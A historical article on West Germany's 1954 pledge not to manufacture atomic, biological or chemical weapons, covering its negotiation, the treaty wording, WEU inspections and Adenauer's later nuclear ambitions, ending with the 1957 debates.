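# West Germany's 1954 pledge not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons

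## How the pledge was negotiated and worded

In October 1954 West Germany pledged not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical (ABC) weapons in its territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made the pledge at a conference of nine Western governments in London, and the conference's closing document of 3 October records it. On 23 October, in Paris, seven of those governments wrote it into Protocol III of the modified Brussels Treaty, which created a defence organisation called Western European Union (WEU). The same agreements ended the Allied occupation and brought West Germany, with its own army, into NATO in May 1955.

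West Germany made the pledge "voluntarily", but it was still under occupation in 1954, and the occupying powers had no intention of letting it make these weapons. Germany repeated and widened the promise at unification in 1990.

### Occupation bans and the plan for a European army

The Allies restricted German atomic work long before they asked West Germany for a pledge. Riecke, in *Die Bundesrepublik Deutschland als Nichtkernwaffenstaat*, a study of how Allied rights shaped Bonn's nuclear renunciation, traces the rules back to the Potsdam conference of August 1945. The victors made complete disarmament an aim of the occupation there. In 1946 the Allied Control Council, the four-power authority over occupied Germany, put plants for radioactive material on its list of prohibited industries. Basic research in nuclear physics could continue if the commander of the occupation zone allowed it.

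When the three Western powers allowed a West German state to form in 1949, they kept the bans. "Atomic means of warfare" came first on the list of forbidden products. A Military Security Board inspected industry and research and vetted patent applications in sensitive fields. The Allied High Commission, which supervised the new state, passed a law prohibiting reactors and any plant able to separate more than one milligram of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, in 24 hours. The Military Security Board could grant exceptions.

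The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the Western powers want German soldiers. That autumn the United States proposed a European army inside NATO that included German troops. France would not accept German divisions under national control, even with a NATO commander above them, and instead proposed a supranational West European army, the European Defence Community (EDC). The British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, later told Parliament that the Western powers had agreed in December 1950 that Germany must be invited to contribute (Hansard, 1954). Adenauer offered the contribution and asked for sovereignty in return.

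The negotiators had to limit German arms without openly treating Germany as a lesser ally, because Bonn would not raise an army on those terms. The EDC treaty did this by restricting where certain arms could be made. In November 1951 a deputy high commissioner told Adenauer that the Allies required a guarantee against German production of ABC weapons, rockets and most military aircraft. France then proposed a clause against making such arms in a "strategically exposed area" unless the EDC's council of ministers decided otherwise. This clause became part of Article 107. The military argument was that an invader should not be able to capture the factories in the first thrust. The rule named no country, but Riecke notes that it affected only the Federal Republic.

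Bonn accepted the clause in February 1952 on the conditions that its troops receive adequate equipment from elsewhere and that the ban be presented in the treaty as a voluntary renunciation. Adenauer met the second condition himself with a letter to the three Western foreign ministers, which was attached to the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty of 27 May 1952. The French National Assembly rejected the EDC on 30 August 1954. The ban on German ABC weapons had never been in dispute, but it now had to be included in another treaty.

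### The London conference

Britain suggested that West Germany join both NATO and the Brussels Treaty, a mutual defence pact that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had concluded in 1948. The pact's preamble included a reference to steps to take if Germany renewed "a policy of aggression". The 1954 revision replaced those words with a sentence about European unity.

The conference met from 28 September to 3 October. France opened with a paper (US State Department, *Memorandum Prepared by the French Delegation*, 1954). Its first principle was non-discrimination, but it proposed a manufacturing ban in exposed zones, to be drawn on a map. Limits on new arms factories would loosen from east to west, and the allies could jointly own plants in the safer zones. According to the US State Department's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* (1954) for 29 September,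 Adenauer asked the French premier, Pierre Mendès-France, whether Germany was to supply soldiers but have no arms factories, which would give the soldiers an "uncanny feeling". Mendès-France replied that the exposed areas need not cover all of Germany or be limited to it.

Nobody could say what the terms "atomic, biological and chemical weapons" covered. The ministers had assumed that the European Defence Community (EDC) governments had already settled the definition, but the American delegation checked with its colleagues and found that this seemed to be wrong. On 30 September the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, circulated a paper that used the EDC clause and Adenauer's 1952 letter as a provisional hypothesis (US State Department, *Memorandum Prepared by the Belgian Delegation*, 1954).

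The US State Department's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* (1954) for the 1 October session records two proposals. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, suggested that Germany simply undertake not to make the arms on the EDC list. Spaak said that everyone accepted the idea of an exposed zone but nobody could define it, so all the continental members should forgo ABC weapons unless the Brussels organisation authorised them. His proposal was the fairest of the schemes discussed. It would in effect have made all of continental Western Europe the exposed zone, and it would have bound France as tightly as Germany. Riecke reports that Spaak could not find enough support for it.

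The next morning, 2 October, Adenauer renounced the manufacture of ABC weapons. He said he did so "ganz freiwillig" (entirely of his own free will), not because of any strategically endangered area. Belgium and the Netherlands made comparable statements. Three days later, in *Rede von Konrad Adenauer vor dem Bundestag über die Neunmächtekonferenz*, Adenauer (1954) told the West German parliament that all three countries had given up these weapons voluntarily. Yet the main text of Western European Union's *Final Act of the Nine-Power Conference* (1954) sets out only the German declaration, and only that declaration was carried into Protocol III. The Belgian and Dutch statements made West Germany's renunciation look less isolated without placing treaty obligations on either country.

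The pledge was one payment in a larger exchange, which the Final Act and Riecke's account allow one to set out by country.

| | Gave | Got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | Consent to West German membership of NATO | Arms control by WEU instead of NATO, ceilings on continental forces, British troops on the continent |
| Britain | Four divisions and a tactical air force, not to leave against the wishes of most Brussels Treaty powers | German troops under NATO command, and a settlement the Americans would support |
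| United States | A conditional offer to renew its assurance of keeping forces in Europe | A German contribution to defence and a new framework for European unity |
| West Germany | The ABC pledge, limits on some conventional arms, inspection, no use of force for reunification | An end to the occupation, NATO and WEU membership, automatic assistance if attacked |

These promises were not equally binding. Britain could set aside its procedure in an acute overseas emergency. Dulles told the conference that no American president could constitutionally bind a successor on where troops were stationed. The German pledge had no emergency clause and no end date. Bonn did get what it wanted on timing. It wanted sovereignty "before or at same time" as rearmament, according to the US State Department's summary of the four-power talks, and the Final Act allowed for either.

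France had also wanted an arms pool, with central ordering and distribution of heavy weapons. The conference referred the proposal to a working group. Mendès-France was still pressing for the pool in Paris on the eve of the signing, according to the US State Department's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* (1954) of the final negotiating session.

### Adenauer's account of the rescue

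In his memoirs, published in 1966, Adenauer presented his statement as the act that freed a deadlocked conference. (He added that Dulles had treated the promise as open to revision if circumstances changed, a claim that became important in the disputes of the 1960s.)

*German Arms Agreement* (1954), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, reported that concessions by France and Germany had broken a 24-hour deadlock over arms control. Eden also supported the chancellor. When asked in the Commons what representations had led to the declaration, he said there had been none and called it "a voluntary act" that had contributed greatly to success (Hansard, *weapons manufacture*).

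Riecke finds that the renunciation was part of the intended deal from the beginning. The dates strongly support this, so Eden's "none" can be true only in a narrow sense. Adenauer had already signed a version of the renunciation in 1952. In July 1954 the office preparing the future defence ministry listed a voluntary renunciation of ABC production among the things Bonn could offer if the EDC failed. On 2 September, three days after the French vote, the British high commissioner brought Adenauer a message from Churchill proposing that Germany limit its own armament to what the EDC talks had agreed. Adenauer replied that he would refuse imposed restrictions but accept self-imposed ones. Eden heard much the same in Bonn later that month, and Dulles proposed a German undertaking in open session the day before Adenauer gave one.

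Adenauer did choose the timing and form of the pledge. His statement removed the need for a map of where the weapons could not be made, the issue that had stalled the conference. The European Defence Community (EDC) clause had restricted Germany through geography without naming it. The new text named Germany and relied on the word "voluntary" to make the restriction seem less discriminatory.

### The text of Protocol III

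Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the official English version in *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955). In Article I, the seven WEU members "take note of and record their agreement with" Adenauer's declaration, in which the Federal Republic undertook "not to manufacture in its territory atomic, biological and chemical weapons". Annex I reproduces the declaration and adds that Germany agrees to supervision, which the treaty assigned to a new Agency for the Control of Armaments.

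The pledge covers only the "manufacture" of these weapons and does not mention possession, control, use or research. Riecke collects several explanations historians have given for this narrow wording: diplomatic haste, careful drafting by the German foreign ministry, a belief that home production was the only conceivable route to a German bomb, and Adenauer's readiness to trade distant commitments for quick results. Riecke adds a simpler one, that the EDC's whole system of control dealt with arms production and the Allies in 1951 had asked only for a guarantee against production. Nobody in London demanded more, so Adenauer had no reason to offer it. This explanation fits the record better than carelessness does, since the same verb had been in use for three years.

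The pledge was also limited to manufacture "in its territory", so its wording did not cover West Germany helping to make a weapon in another country.

Within weeks, members of the British Parliament noticed that the pledge covered making the weapons but not holding them. Hansard (1954) records that on 24 November 1954 the Labour member Woodrow Wyatt asked about Germany holding atomic weapons. Eden answered that any plan to equip German forces with them would need the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. Sydney Silverman then asked him to confirm that, apart from manufacture, Germany was no more forbidden to hold and use such weapons than any other member. Eden did not deny this, but replied that all members would have complete information about one another's armaments. Germany therefore needed its allies' approval to hold atomic weapons, but they could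 give it without changing the pledge.

The pledge covered production but not development or use, a distinction that later summaries often miss. According to the abstract accompanying the treaty text in *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, the Federal Republic renounced the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons.

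Annex II defines an atomic weapon as one that contains, or is designed to contain or use, nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and can cause mass destruction, mass injury or mass poisoning, whether by explosion or by radioactivity alone. A device that only scattered radioactive material would therefore count. The definition also covers any part or material "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" such a weapon, so West Germany could not get around the pledge by making every component and leaving the bomb unassembled.

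Under the pledge, nuclear fuel includes plutonium, uranium-233 (misprinted as "223" in the British text) and uranium-235, including the uranium-235 in uranium enriched above 2.1 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, well below that threshold. Uranium enriched above the threshold counts as nuclear fuel, but whether it counts as a weapon also depends on design and purpose.

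The chemical definition covers equipment expressly designed to use a substance's toxic, asphyxiating, irritant, paralysant, growth-regulating or anti-lubricating properties for military purposes. The biological definition covers equipment designed to use harmful insects, other living or dead organisms, or their toxic products in the same way. Substances and organisms suitable for such equipment also count as weapons, except in quantities that "do not exceed peaceful civilian requirements".

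A general exemption precedes all three definitions. It excludes apparatus, installations, substances and organisms used for civilian purposes or for scientific, medical and industrial research. Factories are listed only if they are "earmarked solely" for weapons production, so a chemical works that made both pesticide and nerve agent would not be a listed factory, although the nerve agent would still be a listed weapon. The drafters had good reason for these limits, since Germany had a large chemical industry and nobody proposed to shut it. As a result, the same reactor or chemical plant could be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner meant to do with it.

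The list of conventional weapons in Annex III includes long-range and guided missiles, influence mines (naval mines set off by a passing ship's effects on its surroundings), warships above 3,000 tons, submarines above 350 tons and strategic bombers. Under Article II, WEU's Council could amend or cancel any of these limits by a two-thirds majority if Bonn requested the change and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. Article I, which covers the ABC weapons, has no such procedure. The Council could refine and update the ABC definitions by unanimous vote, the treaty's default rule, but it had no stated power to release Germany from its pledge. The negotiators made this distinction deliberately because they expected military needs to change the conventional limits, such as the one on submarine size.

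### The fuel limits

The EDC treaty had set a numerical limit as well as a purpose test, but the 1954 text dropped the limit.

The EDC limit was 500 g of nuclear fuel a year. Riecke estimates that a bomb of the period needed about 10 kg of highly enriched uranium, so a country producing at the limit and saving all of it would take 20 years to collect enough for one bomb. In April 1952 Adenauer and the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who advised him on atomic energy, asked the high commissioners to raise the limit to between 2,000 and 3,000 g. At those rates, collecting 10 kg would take five years or three years and four months, respectively. Heisenberg told the commissioners that two or three years would be enough after extensive preparatory work, so he was evidently assuming a bomb needed only 4 to 9 kg. The American and British commissioners refused, citing the psychological effect in their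 own countries. Adenauer then asked for a review after three years, and the Allies settled on two years.

Protocol III sets no annual limit on fissile material. To calm French worries, Adenauer wrote separately to Eden, the conference chairman. According to Riecke, Adenauer promised that for two years Germany would build only one reactor, of no more than 10,000 watts, and store no more than 3,500 g of fissile material. Because this capped the stock rather than yearly output, it can't be used to calculate how long Germany would have needed to accumulate enough for a bomb. The cap was 35 per cent of the amount Riecke gives for a bomb, and three and a half times what two years' production at the EDC limit would have yielded.

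It is unclear whether the reactor limit was 10,000 watts or 10,000 kilowatts. A reactor running on natural uranium makes roughly 1 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At 10,000 watts it would make less than 4 g a year, and the storage cap would hardly matter. At 10,000 kilowatts it would make about 3,650 g a year, close to the cap. The limit may well have been in kilowatts, though this arithmetic does not prove it.

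The letter was also separate from the treaty. Eden described it to the Commons as an undertaking the chancellor had given to Britain and certain other governments. The table of contents in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes betreffend den Beitritt der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zum Brüsseler Vertrag* (1954), the ratification bill sent to parliament in December, lists no such letter. In his speech of 5 October, Adenauer had named free civilian atomic research as a gain over the EDC. That was a generous description of the first two years, when a yearly limit in grams applied, but it was accurate afterwards. The limit was simple to check, but keeping it would have stifled a civilian nuclear industry. Once it expired, inspectors had no fixed quantity to check against and would have to judge purpose instead.

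### Four cases under the wording

Taken literally, the 1954 pledge gives these results:

- An American warhead on a German aircraft is allowed, because nobody has made it in Germany; NATO's later nuclear sharing took this form.
- A bomb made in France with German money is allowed, because the work is done outside German territory; France, West Germany and Italy discussed such a partnership a few years later.
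- Plutonium separated for civilian research is allowed for as long as the use stays civilian, although plutonium is "nuclear fuel" under Annex II.
- A poison gas plant built by a German firm abroad is allowed, as the affair of the Libyan plant at Rabta would show in the 1980s.

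## How compliance was checked

Much of the pledge depended on the purpose of a plant or substance, so checking compliance required inspections. The seven governments gave this work to the Agency for the Control of Armaments, a WEU office in Paris. Protocol IV of Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) sets out its powers. The Agency had to verify that West Germany was not making the weapons it had renounced. It also had to count the heavier arms that each member kept on the European mainland, including tanks, missiles, warships and guns above 90 mm, and compare them with an approved level. Because this count covered every member's forces on the mainland, West Germany was not the only country inspected.

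The Agency's powers were strong on paper. Inspectors had "free access on demand" to plants and depots and could see the accounts. Governments had to tell the Agency where their depots and arms factories were. If the Agency learned of forbidden manufacture, from an inspection or any other source, it had to tell WEU's Council immediately. The Council decided by majority vote, so the accused government had no veto. If the breach was serious, the Council would ask for an explanation. If that was unsatisfactory, the Council could take whatever measures it thought necessary under a procedure "to be determined", but the treaty named no penalty.

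The Agency could work only on the mainland, which exempted the British Isles. NATO inspected the forces and depots that were under its authority. The Agency had to direct its checks to finished weapons and components, "not to processes", and leave goods for civilian use alone. That restriction probably made inspection easier for industry to accept, but it fitted badly with the definitions in Protocol III. A pesticide plant and a nerve agent plant can share much of their chemistry, and the process often reveals what a plant is for.

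### From questionnaire to visit

The Agency described its routine in Western European Union's *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971). It had about 50 staff, including about 20 weapons experts. Each year it sent the governments questionnaires about their stocks, arms production, imports, exports and defence budgets. The staff compared the answers with NATO's annual review of national forces, American and Canadian figures on military aid, and the specialist press. In 15 years they processed nearly 15,000 record cards and made about 850 on-site checks.

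Three experts usually made a visit. One had to speak the country's language and was in most cases a citizen. They always told the national authorities in advance. On arrival they explained their purpose, went through the ledgers and stock cards, and compared these with what the government had declared. Then they counted the weapons, or a sample if there were too many.

On visits to verify non-production, the inspectors could again work from quantities if a controlled product also had civilian uses. If it had none, they looked for signs of forbidden manufacture.

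Comparing figures did turn up errors. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a collection of summarised archive documents from a Luxembourg research centre, includes a report that inspectors at two French depots in the summer of 1957 found considerable differences between the questionnaire and the depots' own records. Advance notice was a weaker part of the system. In May 1975 inspectors visited a French missile factory at Bourges with less than 24 hours' notice. The head of the inspection division wrote afterwards that the short notice had disrupted the preparation of production figures and should be avoided. Longer notice makes sense for getting an accurate count, but it would also make it harder to catch somebody who was hiding something.

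### Visits in West Germany

Robert Allan, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in December 1959 that the non-production checks in Germany had concentrated on aircraft that year, and on warships and guided missiles in the two years before (Hansard, 1959). All of these were conventional items listed in Annex III. Edward Heath, who answered for the Foreign Office in the Commons, gave figures for the next three years in reply to a question about missiles (Hansard, 1963).

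| Year | Inspections in West Germany | Missile sites among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 20 | Two factories, one training school |
| 1961 | 18 | Four depots, one military unit, one factory |
| 1962 | 22 | Three depots, three military units |

In 1962 the inspectors also visited an institution doing civilian rocket research. Fifteen of the 60 inspections were at missile sites, only three of which were factories. Heath did not itemise the other inspections. Visiting a depot or a military unit shows what the army holds, which the pledge did not restrict, but reveals little about what German industry makes.

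Inspecting private factories posed a legal problem because Protocol IV required "due process of law" for private interests. On 14 December 1957 the seven governments signed a convention to provide it. An international tribunal would hear firms' claims for damage caused by an inspection, and could also rule when a firm refused to let inspectors in. All seven governments had to ratify the convention before it took effect. Hansard (1962) records ratification by Britain in July 1960, West Germany in July 1961 and Belgium in April 1962. In April 1963 the Conservative member Anthony Kershaw asked what Britain was doing to get its allies to ratify the convention. Heath said that the government had always urged them to, though four months earlier he had told another member that he saw no need for any action.

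A sixth government ratified the convention in 1966, but the seventh still had not by the end of 1971, according to Western European Union's *L'activité de l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'U.E.O* (1972), the Council's summary of six years' work. Until all seven had ratified, inspectors entered certain private plants only with the firm's agreement. West Germany had accepted compulsory inspection in 1961, but a German company could still refuse because another country's parliament had not acted. In 1959, before any government had ratified the convention, Allan had assured the Commons that inspectors could go anywhere in these countries and "demand to see any installation".

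### Atomic weapons

The Agency did not inspect for atomic weapons in West Germany or anywhere else. In December 1968 the British minister Fred Mulley said that it did not "at present" carry out such controls (Hansard, 1968). An internal Agency note of March 1975 reported that there were still no checks on atomic stocks or on non-production anywhere on the mainland, and this was still the case in 1990.

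France was the main obstacle. Protocol III allowed WEU's Council to decide by majority vote how large a stock of atomic weapons a continental member could hold once it had begun effective production. Among the continental members, only France was building a bomb. Documents summarised by CVCE show how the French argument developed. In February 1961 the French ambassador in London, Jean Chauvel, told the Council that conditions had changed since 1954. He argued that a ceiling would apply to French weapons alone, because the United States now kept atomic weapons on the continent outside WEU's control. Britain answered that the Council still had its authority but had not yet needed to use it. The next year Chauvel's successor, Geoffroy de Courcel, suggested arguing openly that the rule discriminated against France. In July 1967 he promised the Agency every assistance in inspecting French installations,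 except where atomic weapons were concerned.

France's objection about the American stocks was reasonable, but its refusal also affected the separate check on Germany, because the Agency needed a nuclear specialist for both. In 1959 France called the appointment unnecessary and premature, while the other delegations supported it. In November 1961 the Agency explained in writing why it urgently needed a specialist. Hansard's *Western European Union armaments control* records that a British minister answered "No" when asked in the Commons whether the staff now included experts in nuclear weapons. The Agency reported the gap in Western European Union's *Rapport d'activité de l'Agence pendant l'année de contrôle 1962* (1963), and the post was still empty at the end of 1967. Sending inspectors into German atomic plants while France kept its own closed would also have been awkward, since the system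 depended on treating Germany like the others. In October 1963 *The Times* raised the possibility that Bonn might cite the French refusal as a reason to drop its own obligations.

Britain also set limits on inspection. It maintained that its storage sites on the continent, including those for atomic weapons, were NATO facilities that only NATO could inspect.

In his 1968 answer, Mulley also said that all West German nuclear activities were under the safeguards of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom kept account of civilian nuclear material. A nuclear explosive requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the safeguards covered obtaining the material, the hardest step in making one. If a German plant had diverted material from its declared stock, Euratom's accounts should have shown a loss.

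That accounting did not cover the whole pledge. Banned parts such as bomb casings and firing mechanisms contain no nuclear material, and many of the isotopes that a scattering device could use are not nuclear fuel. The accounting also relied on declared stocks, so it would miss a secret plant with its own supply. The Agency's director, Admiral Emilio Ferreri, had foreseen part of this problem in November 1956, while the Euratom treaty was still in draft. He warned that it would be hard to separate civil from military production, as the division of work between the two bodies required, and suggested that they supervise fissile material together.

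Allan gave a different reason for confidence in 1959. He thought West Germany had four or five reactors and could obtain fissile material only from Britain, the United States or Euratom, each of which provided for inspection. He also argued that making a bomb would take enormous installations, a vast supply of electricity and heavy security, none of which could be concealed. This argument is better than anything in the Agency's own record on atomic weapons. It weakened as the German nuclear industry grew, because large installations and stocks of fissile material could then be explained by civilian use.

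### Chemical and biological weapons

The Agency made on-site checks only for the chemical weapons part of the ABC pledge. In May 1960 WEU's Council issued a directive that extended its control work to a provisional list of chemical equipment and products. The procedure was still running in 1990, and *Arms control* (Uyttendaele 1991), a report for WEU's parliamentary assembly, quotes the Council's account of that year. The member states first renewed the list. The Agency asked each state whether it had produced chemical weapons on the mainland, and all said no. None reported holding any. The inspectors then carried out four "agreed non-production measures" at chemical plants and found nothing contrary to the undertakings.

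Four visits in a year were few for an industry of that size. "Agreed" almost certainly means that the firms had consented, which was necessary without ratification. A firm hiding a violation could have refused, though refusing would have raised suspicion. The assembly's defence committee complained that the Council's reports for 1989 left out the inspections, and found the reports for 1990 only a little fuller.

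The Agency seems never to have begun controlling biological weapons. The Council's summary for 1966 to 1971 lists both the biological and atomic sectors as still uncontrolled. In 1990 the member states renewed a list of biological weapons subject to control, but the Agency, "as in previous years", exercised no control over them. Control would have been hard in any case, because Protocol III exempted medical and scientific research and the Agency was not supposed to examine processes, which would have left little to inspect in a microbiology laboratory.

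### Allegations of a breach

Most suspicions voiced in the British Parliament concerned things the pledge did not forbid. In April 1963 the Labour member John Rankin asked where Germany was training the nuclear scientists it was sending to the Middle East. Heath replied that, as far as he knew, this was not a matter for the Agency. He added that the Agency was satisfied with the results of its visits, which was true but did not bear on atomic weapons.

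William Warbey, also Labour, had made a more serious charge in the 1959 debate. He said that nothing in the treaty stopped Germany from making nuclear weapons jointly with France on French soil, and that there was good reason to believe such arrangements were already under way. Allan replied that this would be impossible if the Agency was controlling the level of armaments, because it would notice the French making more than they were permitted. But the Agency did not control French atomic weapons, then or later. Warbey's suspicion also had a basis in fact. CVCE's *Armaments control* describes a secret agreement that France, West Germany and Italy signed in November 1957, which WEU learned about only afterwards.

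The best-documented false declaration was French and did not involve ABC weapons. In 1970 the Agency found that France had left Mirage V aircraft out of its declarations, including some built for Israel and held back by an embargo. The Agency's information division proposed informally inviting the French authorities to supply the missing data.

### What the clean record was worth

Warbey called the safeguards "illusory". CVCE's historians conclude that the Agency did succeed in one thing, restoring trust between France and Germany. They note that most of its internal quarrels arose from Franco-British rivalry and that the Germans gave little trouble. France had feared that a rearmed Germany would exceed its limits, but Bonn did not finish raising the 12 divisions it had promised until the end of 1963.

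Slow German rearmament would have calmed the French even without inspectors, which weakens the claim that inspections reassured them. Good relations also don't prove that the checks were thorough. After visiting factories in France in 1958, the Agency reported that relations had been most friendly because it had accepted the limits the French authorities imposed. Still, the system gave allied officers and officials a regular reason to enter German depots and factories and compare what they saw with what Bonn had declared. The Agency argued in 1971 that years of cross-checked records were worth more than any single inspection, which is convincing for tanks and aircraft.

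The record is much thinner for ABC weapons. Finding no violations is evidence of compliance only if inspectors would probably have found any that existed. Suppose that 40 chemical plants could have made a forbidden agent, that one did, and that the Agency visited four at random each year. It would have had a 10 per cent chance of visiting that plant in any one year and about a 65 per cent chance over ten years. The chance of catching the violation would have been lower, since managers had notice of visits and could refuse them. The Agency made no visits at all for atomic and biological weapons, so it had no chance of catching a violation that way, and its clean record is not evidence that Germany complied.

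The Agency blurred this difference in its annual reports. In the report for 1982, it stated that it had no control over nuclear warheads, but also that its examination of documents had confirmed that no country was producing weapons it had pledged not to make. The good reasons to believe that West Germany built no atomic bomb come from Euratom's accounts, the scale of the facilities required and the presence of allied forces, rather than from the Agency's checks.

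### The end of the controls

The Agency's work shrank in stages. WEU's Council lifted the limits on German warships in July 1980 and those on missiles and strategic bombers in June 1984, using the 1954 treaty's amendment procedure for conventional arms. After that, the ABC pledge was the only German undertaking left to verify. The Agency also faced pressure over its net cost, which had risen from 2.9 million francs in 1966 to 4.3 million in 1971. In 1981 the British Foreign Office wanted fewer inspections to save money, but France and Italy blocked its wider plan to cut the cost of WEU's ministerial bodies by about 15 per cent.

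WEU closed its ministerial bodies in Paris at the end of June 1990. The Agency kept what Uyttendaele called "residual tasks" in ABC control, and German unification that October extended its area, in theory, to the former East Germany. Uyttendaele's committee proposed lending the Agency to the United Nations to help verify the chemical disarmament of Iraq. By then governments in Geneva were negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons with its own inspectorate. West Germany had already tested the proposed methods in 1989 at a chemical plant and an air force ammunition depot. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a National Trial Inspection* (1989) describes the plant inspection, and its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes the depot inspection.

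## How the pledge fared in the nuclear disputes of 1956 to 1975

### Whether the pledge was meant to last

The 1954 pledge had no end date, but Adenauer later described it as conditional. In his 1966 memoirs he wrote that after he renounced ABC weapons in London, Dulles came over and said, loudly enough for the whole room to hear, that the chancellor had surely meant his declaration, like every declaration in international law, to hold only *rebus sic stantibus*. The phrase means "as things stand" and refers to the doctrine that a treaty obligation may lapse if circumstances change fundamentally. Adenauer answered just as loudly that Dulles had understood him correctly, and nobody else spoke.

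The conference records do not support this story. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, drew on unpublished papers from the chancellor's estate and the minutes of the Federal Defence Council, a cabinet committee. They report that the official American record contains no such remark and that nobody has found one in American, British or French diplomatic correspondence. In 1965 Adenauer asked two former staff members what they remembered. Herbert Blankenhorn could not recall the remark. Walter Hallstein confirmed its gist but doubted that all the delegates had accepted it without objection.

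Count Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, Adenauer's military adviser and interpreter at the meeting, remembered a different exchange. In a letter cited in Schwarz's 1989 essay *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, he wrote that Dulles thanked Adenauer and said he knew what the renunciation meant to him. Adenauer replied that he wanted his twelve divisions first, and "then we can talk further". Dulles smiled and left. Kielmansegg was sure that neither man used the Latin phrase. He was writing 35 years after the event, but he had less reason than Adenauer to embellish the story. When the memoirs appeared, Adenauer was campaigning against the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have made Germany's non-nuclear status much harder to change.

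Adenauer mentioned no reservation in October 1954, either to parliament or to his party's executive. He told the executive that a hydrogen bomb cost 10 million dollars and that Germany obviously could not make one. The first documented use of the clause was at a cabinet meeting on 20 July 1956. The press had just reported the Radford plan, an American proposal to cut 800,000 troops and rely more on nuclear weapons. Adenauer told his ministers that if the whole free world changed its armaments, they would have to see the German obligation as subject to the clause.

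In October 1956 Adenauer told the cabinet that West Germany should use Euratom, then still under negotiation, to gain the ability to make nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. According to an extract from the minutes of 19 December, he wanted to demand that they be made in West Germany, which the pledge plainly prohibited. In January 1957 the chancellery asked everyone who had received the minutes to exchange the page containing this statement, and the official version does not include it.

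Adenauer included Dulles in his account only after Dulles died in May 1959. He gave this version to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, in July 1960 and to the American ambassador a few days later. On 20 October 1961 he told the Defence Council that Dulles had made the remark "privately". Geppert and Löttel think a private hint is possible. Dulles did not want a German bomb, but he also did not want treaties to restrict NATO unnecessarily. A private remark would explain why the conference records do not mention it, although the evidence for it is mostly Adenauer's own word.

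Even if Dulles made the remark, it would have changed little, because by Adenauer's own account the doctrine applied to every declaration in international law. The doctrine also requires a fundamental change of circumstances, so Adenauer's later claims that Germany could revoke the pledge "at any time" went well beyond it.

Historians disagree about what Adenauer wanted. Schwarz argues that he never accepted non-nuclear status as permanent and would probably have followed Britain and France if he could. According to Geppert and Löttel, Marc Trachtenberg goes further and treats a sovereign German nuclear force as Adenauer's central, carefully hidden aim. Henning Köhler, one of his biographers, holds that Adenauer gave up the bomb for good in 1954, under pressure, and dismisses the remark about twelve divisions as idle talk. Geppert and Löttel conclude that he wanted to keep the question open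 and used the clause as a rhetorical reservation, but took no concrete step to revise the pledge.

Geppert and Löttel's reading fits the evidence best. Köhler may be right about October 1954, but by 1956 Adenauer was not treating the matter as closed. The difficulty with Trachtenberg's reading is that Geppert and Löttel found no detailed discussion of whether Germany could build a bomb, how long it would take or who would protect the country in the meantime. A government seriously planning a national force would have needed to answer those questions.

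### Joint weapons work with France and Italy

The pledge prohibited manufacture only on West German territory, and French ministers saw that it did not cover production abroad. A few weeks after the Suez crisis of 1956, Adenauer told the French premier, Guy Mollet, that he was uneasy about having a friend with nuclear weapons while he had none. Mollet answered that in that case they must have their own in five years.

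On 17 January 1957 Franz Josef Strauss, the West German defence minister, signed the Colomb-Béchar protocol, a secret agreement with his French counterpart. CVCE describes it as a very general text covering all military programmes, including atomic ones. Geppert and Löttel think it was mainly about delivery systems that might later carry nuclear warheads. In November a new French defence minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, proposed that German researchers work with French scientists at existing establishments in France. Strauss recalled in his memoirs that Chaban-Delmas told him the Germans were "free to do that abroad".

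Chaban-Delmas read the text of the pledge correctly. It would not even have barred West Germany from acquiring a bomb built in France, although it would have barred German firms from making specially designed parts for that bomb in West Germany.

Italy joined through the secret agreement of 25 November 1957. That same day the French premier, Félix Gaillard, discussed nuclear cooperation with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, but did not mention the agreement. In April 1958 the three countries' defence ministers agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 per cent and Italy 10 per cent.

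Adenauer encouraged the work but kept his distance. According to Strauss, he said, "Do it, but if there's trouble, I know nothing." Strauss had an interest in sharing the responsibility with him, but the remark fits the secrecy of the affair.

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and stopped the project abruptly. He wanted a French force under French control, and in October he decided to build one. Partners who paid for more than half of the enrichment plant could have claimed a say in its use. Their dependence on the United States probably counted against them too. After leaving office, Adenauer asked de Gaulle about nuclear cooperation between France and other European countries. De Gaulle replied that those countries' governments were too attached to NATO.

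In July 1960, de Gaulle told Adenauer that Germany could not renounce atomic weapons forever if other powers kept them. Adenauer did not pursue the suggestion. He believed that France could never replace American protection, least of all for West Berlin.

### American warheads on German weapons

The pledge also left West Germany free to hold nuclear weapons made elsewhere. Adenauer told journalists in 1957 that the country could not manufacture them but could certainly "use" them. He argued on military grounds that an attacker would strike the worst-equipped troops first, so German soldiers without nuclear weapons beside nuclear-armed allies would be "cattle for slaughter".

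At a press conference in early April 1957, Adenauer called tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, a further development of artillery. Eighteen German physicists replied with the Göttingen Declaration. One of them, Heisenberg, had helped Adenauer bargain over the fuel limits in 1952. The physicists argued that a small country protected itself best by voluntarily giving up possession of atomic weapons of every kind, a step beyond the 1954 pledge, which did not cover possession. They also said that none of them would help make, test or use such weapons.

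In May Adenauer told his party's executive that 67 per cent of people in a survey opposed nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces. He feared the issue could ruin his election campaign, but his Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won an absolute majority that September.

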